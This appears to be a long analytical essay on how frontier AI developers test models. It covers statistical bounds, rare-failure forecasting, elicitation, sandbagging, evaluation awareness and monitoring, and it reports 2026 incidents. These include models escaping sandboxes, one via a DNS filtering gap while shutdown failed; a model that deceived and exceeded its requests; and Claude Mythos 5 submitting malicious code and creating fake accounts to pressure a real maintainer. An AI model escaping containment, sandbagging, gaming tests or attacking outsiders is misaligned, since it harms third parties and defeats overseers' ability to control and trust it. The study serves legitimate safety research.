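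OpenAI attaches no probability to "sufficiently". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, finds that their frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Outsiders also have trouble checking the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time, and found that each included useful details missing from the other two.

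### The argument from inability

For several years, the main reason to think a language model could not cause a catastrophe was that it was not capable enough. Suppose an attack has five necessary steps and the attacker cannot do the third without help. If the model cannot do the third step either, the attack fails. The probability of harm through the model is the product of many factors, and because one of them is zero, the product is zero even though most of the others are unknown.

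The strongest argument capability testing can provide is that a model cannot perform a step an attacker needs, because the developer then doesn't have to estimate the most uncertain of the other steps leading to harm. The argument holds only if the step really is necessary, the attacker has no other way to do it, and testing has established an upper limit on the model's ability. Testers may miss that limit because they fail to draw out the model's best performance, or because a model that recognises a test may perform below its ability. OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it regards any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

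Developers can allow for this by leaving a margin below the threshold. If the threshold on a task set is 80 per cent, better prompting is unlikely to raise a model's score from 5 per cent to the threshold, but it might easily raise it from 70. The argument from inability is therefore convincing for models far below a threshold and weak for models just under it, and it no longer applies once a model passes.

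In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had so far been confident its models were safe to release, even without safeguards, in the areas it tracked because their capabilities were limited, but that it expected this to change soon. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reports that by the end of that year, recent models had crossed developers' thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Less than a year and a half after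 its April 2025 statement, OpenAI could no longer argue that its models were safe because their capabilities were limited.

Once a model can perform the dangerous step, its developer has to argue that something else will prevent the harm. OpenAI lists the claims it might make: that the model refuses dangerous requests and attackers cannot get around the refusals, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, the developer may claim that it has good values, follows instructions, works under effective oversight, or has no means of acting on the outside world.

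These claims are about how models and people behave, so the number of people involved matters. Suppose each would-be attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past every safeguard. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent if 1,000 people try independently, and over 99 per cent if 50,000 do. The developer therefore needs to know how often its safeguards fail to within a very small fraction of a per cent.

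### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers give a model 10,000 independent chances to do something dangerous and it never does. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model doesn't fail in 10,000 trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than the bound, testers would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. But a rate of 3 in 10,000 would still produce 30,000 failures in 100 million uses.

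| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate left open | Failures that rate would produce in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, so the bound doesn't mean that 30,000 failures are likely. A model with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, for example, has a 61 per cent chance of getting through the 10,000 trials without a failure, and would then fail about 5,000 times in 100 million uses. A failure also may not cause harm, since most people who receive a dangerous answer will do nothing with it. It may be tolerable for a model to give 30,000 rude or mistaken answers, but even one answer that helps with a weapon that could kill thousands might be too many.

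Kaplan and Garrick use the same mathematics for reactor accidents that nobody has imagined, with years of service in place of trials. A Bayesian who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely gets almost the same bound. One who has other grounds for thinking the model safe can start from a lower estimate, but any resulting reduction in the bound comes from those grounds rather than from the tests.

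Real tests are often weaker than the table suggests because the trials are not independent. Testers might sample 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, for 10,000 trials. If the model always fails on some prompts and never on others, the repeated answers add nothing, and the test amounts to only 100 trials. The bound is then about 3 in 100, a hundred times weaker. The calculation also does not apply to requests that no tester thought of.

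A developer could respond by running more tests, and it can afford a million automated trials of a short question. Running a million trials of a task that takes an agent many hours, or having experts read a million answers, is much harder. No developer can run as many trials before release as its users will send requests afterwards, because a company that serves billions of requests a day would have to spend as much on testing as on the service.

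### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A test that finds no dangerous answers still contains more information than the simple count uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows how to extract it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that is refused once may get a dangerous answer on the thousandth attempt. Every request therefore has an "elicitation probability", the paper's term for the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. This probability may differ enormously between two requests that have never produced a dangerous answer.

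Jones and colleagues measure this probability for each request in a test set and look at the most dangerous ones. As the number of requests grows, the worst of them gets worse. They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple rule. If S(ψ) is the share of requests with a score above ψ, then

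ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a and b are constants and a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. To forecast the worst of n requests, they find the score that only one request in n should exceed.

The line implies that −ln p for the worst request falls as a power of the number of requests. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in requests halves −ln p. OpenAI used a formula of the same form to forecast GPT-4's programming ability, but with computing power as the variable where Jones and colleagues use the number of requests.

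| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Chance that it gets a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 9.2 | 0.01 per cent |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4.6 | 1 per cent |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.3 | 10 per cent |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.15 | 32 per cent |

Testers who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen nothing dangerous. They would still have learned from the forecast that the first 100,000 requests would probably include one with a one-in-three chance of success.

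The method can also estimate the chance of at least one dangerous answer across all requests, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single request is very dangerous, because small chances add up over many requests.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on simulated deployments small enough to measure, so that they could check its forecasts. They had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used as few as 100 of these requests to forecast how two Claude models, and the versions of those models before post-training, would respond to up to 90,000 others. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a standard curve to all the scores instead of just the highest.

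The method's forecasts of the worst request were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of 250) for the simpler method. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler one. Underestimates are the more serious error because they would encourage a developer to release a model that it should hold back.

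If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude and the 72 per cent success rate cover the same forecasts, the unsuccessful ones must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error in absolute terms was below two percentage points. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 requests were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 20.

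For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, because this takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a telltale term. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

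Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasting method on behaviour that no user had asked for. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a business writes to make a model act as a sales or medical assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of how likely the worst instructions were to produce the bad choice were off by about 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where the probability of the bad choice had stayed below 50 per cent throughout the test set. Answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of what a model would do in the middle of a long task, as the researchers acknowledge.

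This method is a substantial improvement on counting failures. It makes one part of the risk calculation, the step from a stream of requests to the model's behaviour, close to an actuarial problem, with a defined group of cases and a tested rule for estimating the extremes. It is the best evidence that pre-release testing can produce well-grounded probabilities of rare events.

But Jones and colleagues assume that requests after release come from the same distribution as the test requests, differing only in number, and they did not study attackers who adapt. Someone who wants dangerous instructions will read what has worked for others and change tactics when a method fails, and thousands of people may do this at once. Their requests are not random draws from any distribution that existed at the time of the test, so the calculation lacks the group of similar cases that Knight considered necessary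 for measuring risk.

Another concern is that the tests covered at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would cover six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but the fit depends on only ten points, and they warn that a small test set may not reach the part of the distribution where the rule holds. The formula for pretraining loss also fitted well within its range but did much worse on distant extrapolations.

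Some of these problems shrink if the developer applies the method to live traffic, as Jones and colleagues recommend. The requests are then real, the sample grows every day, and the highest elicitation probability so far indicates how close the model is to a serious failure. This would give the company earlier warning than waiting for a failure, but only after it had released the model.

### Whether test results change decisions

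Test results can lead a developer to cancel a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what someone had asked it to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

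A company in a race with well-funded competitors gave up a product because of what its testers found, which is strong evidence that pre-release testing is not only for show. Tests are also best at establishing this kind of finding. Testers who catch a model deceiving them know that it can and sometimes does deceive. If they catch no deception, they can only put a bound on how often it happens.

The reported reasons, however, concerned the model's propensities rather than a dangerous ability crossing a threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Because OpenAI did not say what standard the model had to meet, outsiders cannot tell how close it came to being released. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

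The record of responses to test findings is much worse when outsiders do the testing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, covers 449 evaluation reports that governments, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Policy documents or processes had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

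These figures are a minimum for how often companies respond, because a company may fix a problem quietly or without crediting whoever found it. OpenAI acted on its own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the figures don't show whether companies act more readily on their own tests than on outside ones. A regulator or insurer who wants to treat testing as a safeguard still needs to know how often a bad result leads to a repair. For outside tests, the public record documents a repair in one significant case out of seven. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly concludes that outsiders have no reliable way to verify the companies' claims in general.

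*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations put the burden of proof on the public, because they let AI companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. In most dangerous industries, a company has to show that its product is safe. The essay adds that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety.

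The objection is right about models below a threshold, which a company may release if the tests find nothing. It is less fair to the rules for models above it, because OpenAI's framework requires the company to make a positive case that its safeguards are adequate. But OpenAI makes that case to its own committee and leadership. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, moved some way towards the critics by saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says one obstacle is the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

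### Dangers that arise before release

Testing before release protects the public only if the danger begins with release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* lists ways a model can do harm before release. Employees can misuse it, thieves can steal it, and it can take harmful actions on its own while the company is training it or using it internally.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The model had accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, tightened its sandboxes and began rewriting its Preparedness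 Framework.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes a similar incident a month later, on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and the company's mechanism for shutting it down failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release.

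Neither escape involved a released product, so even a perfect pre-release assessment would have come too late to prevent either one. The August incident is a particular problem for the idea of testing first, because the test itself led to the accident. Testers can only find out whether a model can break into computer systems by letting it try, and if the sandbox is weaker than they believe, they are running the experiment on the outside world. Krohn and Weyer described the same difficulty with testing reactor safety.

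Companies and governments have started to accept that risks arise before release. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities, and the UK AI Security Institute stated in October that risks now arise during development. Some safety policies already allowed for this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that they include schedules for testing during training as well as before and after release, and commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. But a halt depends on a test finding the ability in time, and between tests a model in training may gain an ability that nobody is looking for.

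### Assessors inside the companies

In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Jacob Charnock and colleagues propose placing independent assessors inside AI developers, with the same kind of access as employees to systems, staff and documents. They point out that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before release, while much of the risk now depends on how a company uses and controls its models internally. The assessors would work continuously and cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear route for raising an alarm.

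Searching the records of a company's training runs and internal use would give an assessor far more examples of a model's behaviour than an outside tester could produce in a few weeks. These examples would also include real work, done in conditions much closer to those the model will face after release. The records would not show how people outside the company will use the model once it is released.

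Anthropic pledged to host outside assessors, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September 2026. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the terms. The assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved at different points in training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

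Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI assessing whether training rewarded the model for working against its developer, whether strong tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has tried during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

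Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. It is also narrower than the continuous oversight that Charnock and colleagues recommend, since it lasts only four months. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's version will provide meaningful oversight. In both cases, the company being assessed decides whom to admit and what to show them.

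Access alone would not be enough, because nothing obliges a company to act on what assessors find, as Casper and his colleagues documented. They compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal arrangements for access, for the company's response, and for checking afterwards that it has fixed the problems found.

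## Experiments on the gap between what a test draws out and what a model can do

Even an assessor with full access to a company can only observe what a model does under the conditions someone has tried, so a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do. One successful break-in to a practice network shows that the model can do it, but a hundred failures don't rule it out, because a better prompt, another tool or a longer run might have worked.

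*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes the distinction more exact. A model exhibits an ability if it does well on a representative set of tasks, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. If the task is to translate French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French dictionary is not. To show that a model lacks an ability, testers would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and they can only try some of them. People who can retrain the model or connect it to new tools may draw out more abilities than prompting does.

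A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that every model in one analysis of its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat some of the time. Successful cheating raises a model's score above its real ability, so testers have to read the test records as well as count the successes.

A test score can understate a model's ability because the testers elicited it poorly, because people later find better ways to use the same model, or because the model deliberately underperforms.

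### Recovering an ability that researchers hid

Testers can measure how well they draw out a model's ability only if they know its true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues made this possible by training models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The main tasks were programming, mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

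Fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples, usually worked well. On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Training on examples from one subject often recovered the ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

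Poor examples recovered much less of the hidden ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, performance rose above that model's level but often stayed far below the hidden level, however many examples they added. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions of such tests. When the task was to explain errors in code, even good examples left performance far below the hidden level.

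Testers who have no good examples can let the model make many attempts and reinforce the ones that succeed. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors, but only when the model's visible attempts were good enough to start from. It worked less well in mathematics, where the model was imitating one that hardly ever found a correct solution. One procedure generated 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in all. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would produce about six correct answers in the first round, while one that succeeds once in a million would have a 3 per cent chance of producing any in the whole run.

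Frontier models may develop abilities that no human expert can demonstrate, and testers will then have to rely on reinforcement learning to draw them out. This suits hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked, much better than biology, where the only sure way to check a new laboratory procedure is to carry it out.

The experiments may also make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues hid most of the abilities with brief extra training, which further training can easily undo. In a toy task, models with the password built in from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Abilities hidden for other reasons may be even harder to find.

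### Gains that arrive after the test

A perfect test on the day of release could still underestimate what people will do with the model a year later. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it choose among many draft answers. To compare them, they calculated each technique's compute-equivalent gain:

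gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the computing power needed to reach the same score without the technique. A gain of 5 means the technique raised the score as much as training with five times the computing power.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it.

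| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, then taking a majority vote | Over 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks, over 6 on two in science | Over 64 and over 16 times |
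| Training on human feedback | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | Unchanged |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their estimates are only lower limits. They also did not know how much several techniques would add when combined.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because developers build many of these techniques into their models before testing. Test results for a reasoning model, for example, already include much of the gain that step-by-step prompting used to add. But large gains continued after 2023, as shown by the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 at nearly equal pretraining loss.

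A model's results still depend heavily on how much time and computing power it gets during use. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises a test in which UK AISI had Anthropic's model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Its results kept improving as the institute allowed it more text to work with, up to 100 million tokens.

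The results had not levelled off, so the test showed what the model could do on the institute's budget, but not its limit. An attacker could also keep trying until an attempt succeeded.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it can. Researchers have produced this behaviour in experiments, and testers do not yet detect it reliably. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team had to identify those two.

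After 160 hours, the testers had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones as underperforming. After another 80 hours, when they could also train the models, they got two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

The testers were much better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the same test brought the underperforming models up to their full ability. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The original tests had underestimated these honest models because of ordinary weak elicitation.

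Getting a model to stop hiding an ability may be enough for a decision about dangerous abilities, because the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do. Detecting that the model was hiding something matters more for judging how it tends to behave, since a model that has learned to hide an ability may behave badly in other ways.

Taylor and colleagues warn against inferring a detection rate from these results. Their study involved ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of testers. People had also trained the models to underperform, whereas a model that underperformed through its own reasoning might reveal this in that reasoning, or might resist attempts to draw out its ability. Training a model to draw out its ability also requires correct answers, which testers may not have for the most dangerous tasks.

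### METR's checks on GPT-5

When METR assessed GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used an AI system to review the reasoning that the model wrote while working (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR then asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

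Reading a model's reasoning works best when a task is too complicated for the model to do without writing its reasoning down. METR tested this by giving models clues to problems they could not otherwise solve. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automatic monitor could almost always detect this from the reasoning. A complicated plan to fail a test should therefore be visible too, but a simple habit of doing worse in tests might not be.

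*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes METR's account of another check, in which METR planted false labels in some of its tasks. GPT-5 was more likely to refuse a task when the label described it as a test of dangerous cybersecurity abilities, but it rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. Someone who saw only the answers might have attributed the refusals to general caution.

The checklist depends on the company's honesty. METR used one again when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, but could not publish the answers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's approach is still better than reporting a score alone, because METR sets out the assumptions behind the score and looks for evidence against them. METR expected that keeping this up as models improved would take considerable work.

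### Whether models recognise tests

GPT-5's response to the false labels is an example of evaluation awareness. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025. They showed nine frontier models 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. The best model scored an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5.

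Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer material and chose the best questions for each of 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each company scored highest among that company's models. The measurement has weaknesses. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, and about 11 per cent of the variation in one experiment came from which model had written the records.

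Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Anthropic reported that the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Models may also recognise tests without saying so.

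Awareness can distort a measurement of propensity in either direction. A model that believes someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse, because nothing it does there would hurt anyone. Suppose a model suspects a test of its conduct in a share s of runs. The rate of misbehaviour that testers observe is then

observed rate = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

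where r₁ is the rate when it suspects a test and r₀ is the rate when it does not. The risk after release depends mostly on r₀. If r₀ is 60 per cent and the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious, testers will observe 60 per cent when s is zero but only 6 per cent when s is 90 per cent. The model would look ten times safer without having become any safer in ordinary use.

Researchers have two partial remedies for models' awareness of being tested. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the internal signals associated with this awareness also changed a model's behaviour, which suggests that testers could suppress the awareness and rerun the test. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up that produced records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use, but it covers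 only a limited range of scenarios.

### The July 2026 incident

An accident at UK AISI in July 2026 gave researchers a rare chance to compare how a model behaves towards real people with how it behaves in simulations. The institute had challenged several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, as a test of cybersecurity skills. It left internet access on and, for at least some models, turned off the safeguards against misuse. UK AISI reported that in 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. That model went outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

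In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. They restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. After about four such edits, when asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But after 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run.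 When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Of the seven models in this experiment, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The other six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This supports Jones and colleagues' caution about judging how a model behaves in long tasks from its answers to questions.

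Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 new simulated scenarios and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 per cent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 per cent |
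| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 per cent |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs, but when asked, it identified the test's purpose 45 per cent of the time. Because of this difference between the models, Järviniemi and colleagues could not say whether the newer ones were better aligned or just better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

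Test awareness could explain the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in 99.5 per cent of runs and never attacked when it did. Its underlying attack rate could then match Mythos 5's 60 per cent while its overall rate was only 0.3 per cent. If it suspected a test in 80 per cent of runs, its attack rate in the rest would be at most 1.5 per cent. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, but models can recognise a test without writing that they have, and nobody knows how often Mythos 5.1 did.

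GPT-6 Astra's result may be too high, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that its tool outputs were fabricated. It might have acted differently if it had believed they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, since Mythos 5 was wrong about what was simulated. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, all the clearly invalid arguments the models gave were for the maintainer being simulated, which would make the attack acceptable.

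This kind of biased reasoning also weakens the method METR used on GPT-5, because a monitor that reads all of a model's reasoning can still be misled if the model has reached a convenient conclusion. Anthropic had a similar incident with Mythos 5, and concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios, but that is not reassuring either. Its main reasons for stopping were practical obstacles rather than the harm it might do. The replays changed the starting point slightly, beginning when the attack was already under way, and in them the model frequently continued the attack.

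### Whether a measured gap can become a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", a margin below the danger threshold wide enough to cover later improvements. If later techniques typically improve a model as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would, a developer could act as soon as a model comes within a factor of 20 in training compute of the threshold. This would make latent capability calculable enough for practical purposes, since the developer would need only an upper limit on the gap.

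The idea works best for weak elicitation, because developers can hide abilities in copies of their own model, measure how much their testers recover, and set the margin accordingly. They can repeat the measurement, and they know the true answer. But the method still assumes that deliberately hidden abilities are about as hard to find as those nobody knows about.

Past gains are a weak guide to later ones. A 20-fold margin would have covered many of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, but not the gains of over 2,000-fold in mathematics or over 3,900-fold in following instructions. A 4,000-fold margin would have covered everything in their table, but it equals almost 11 years of growth if training budgets grow tenfold every three years. Few developers would accept treating a model as dangerous that far in advance. Margins specific to each ability could be smaller, but none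 of the benchmarks in the table measures a dangerous ability.

Even the largest past gain is not a safe upper limit. If 10 new techniques are developed and their gains come from the same distribution as those of the 14 in the survey, which is a generous assumption, each of the 24 is equally likely to have the largest gain. The chance that a new technique exceeds the largest past gain is therefore 10/24, or about 42 per cent. Combining techniques could exceed it sooner.

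A margin can work over short periods. After assessing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating beyond human control. It later found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend, and confirmed the judgement. But this was a single case, and METR's conclusion depended on there being no critical change in the model's design, training incentives or means of acting. The time horizon estimate was also very uncertain, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

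No fixed margin protects against deliberate underperformance, because the size of the gap depends on the model. A developer can use a method like that of Ruan and colleagues to check a suspicious score against a prediction from the model's other results, but this fails if the model also deliberately underperforms on those tests. Margins help even less with propensity. Multiplying GPT-5.5's rate of zero by any safety factor still gives zero, although it attacked frequently in the replays.

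How long a margin must last depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can test it again whenever a promising technique appears, and restrict it if necessary. Once the weights are public, the margin has to cover every technique anyone invents for as long as people keep copies.

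## Probability models that turn test results into estimates of harm

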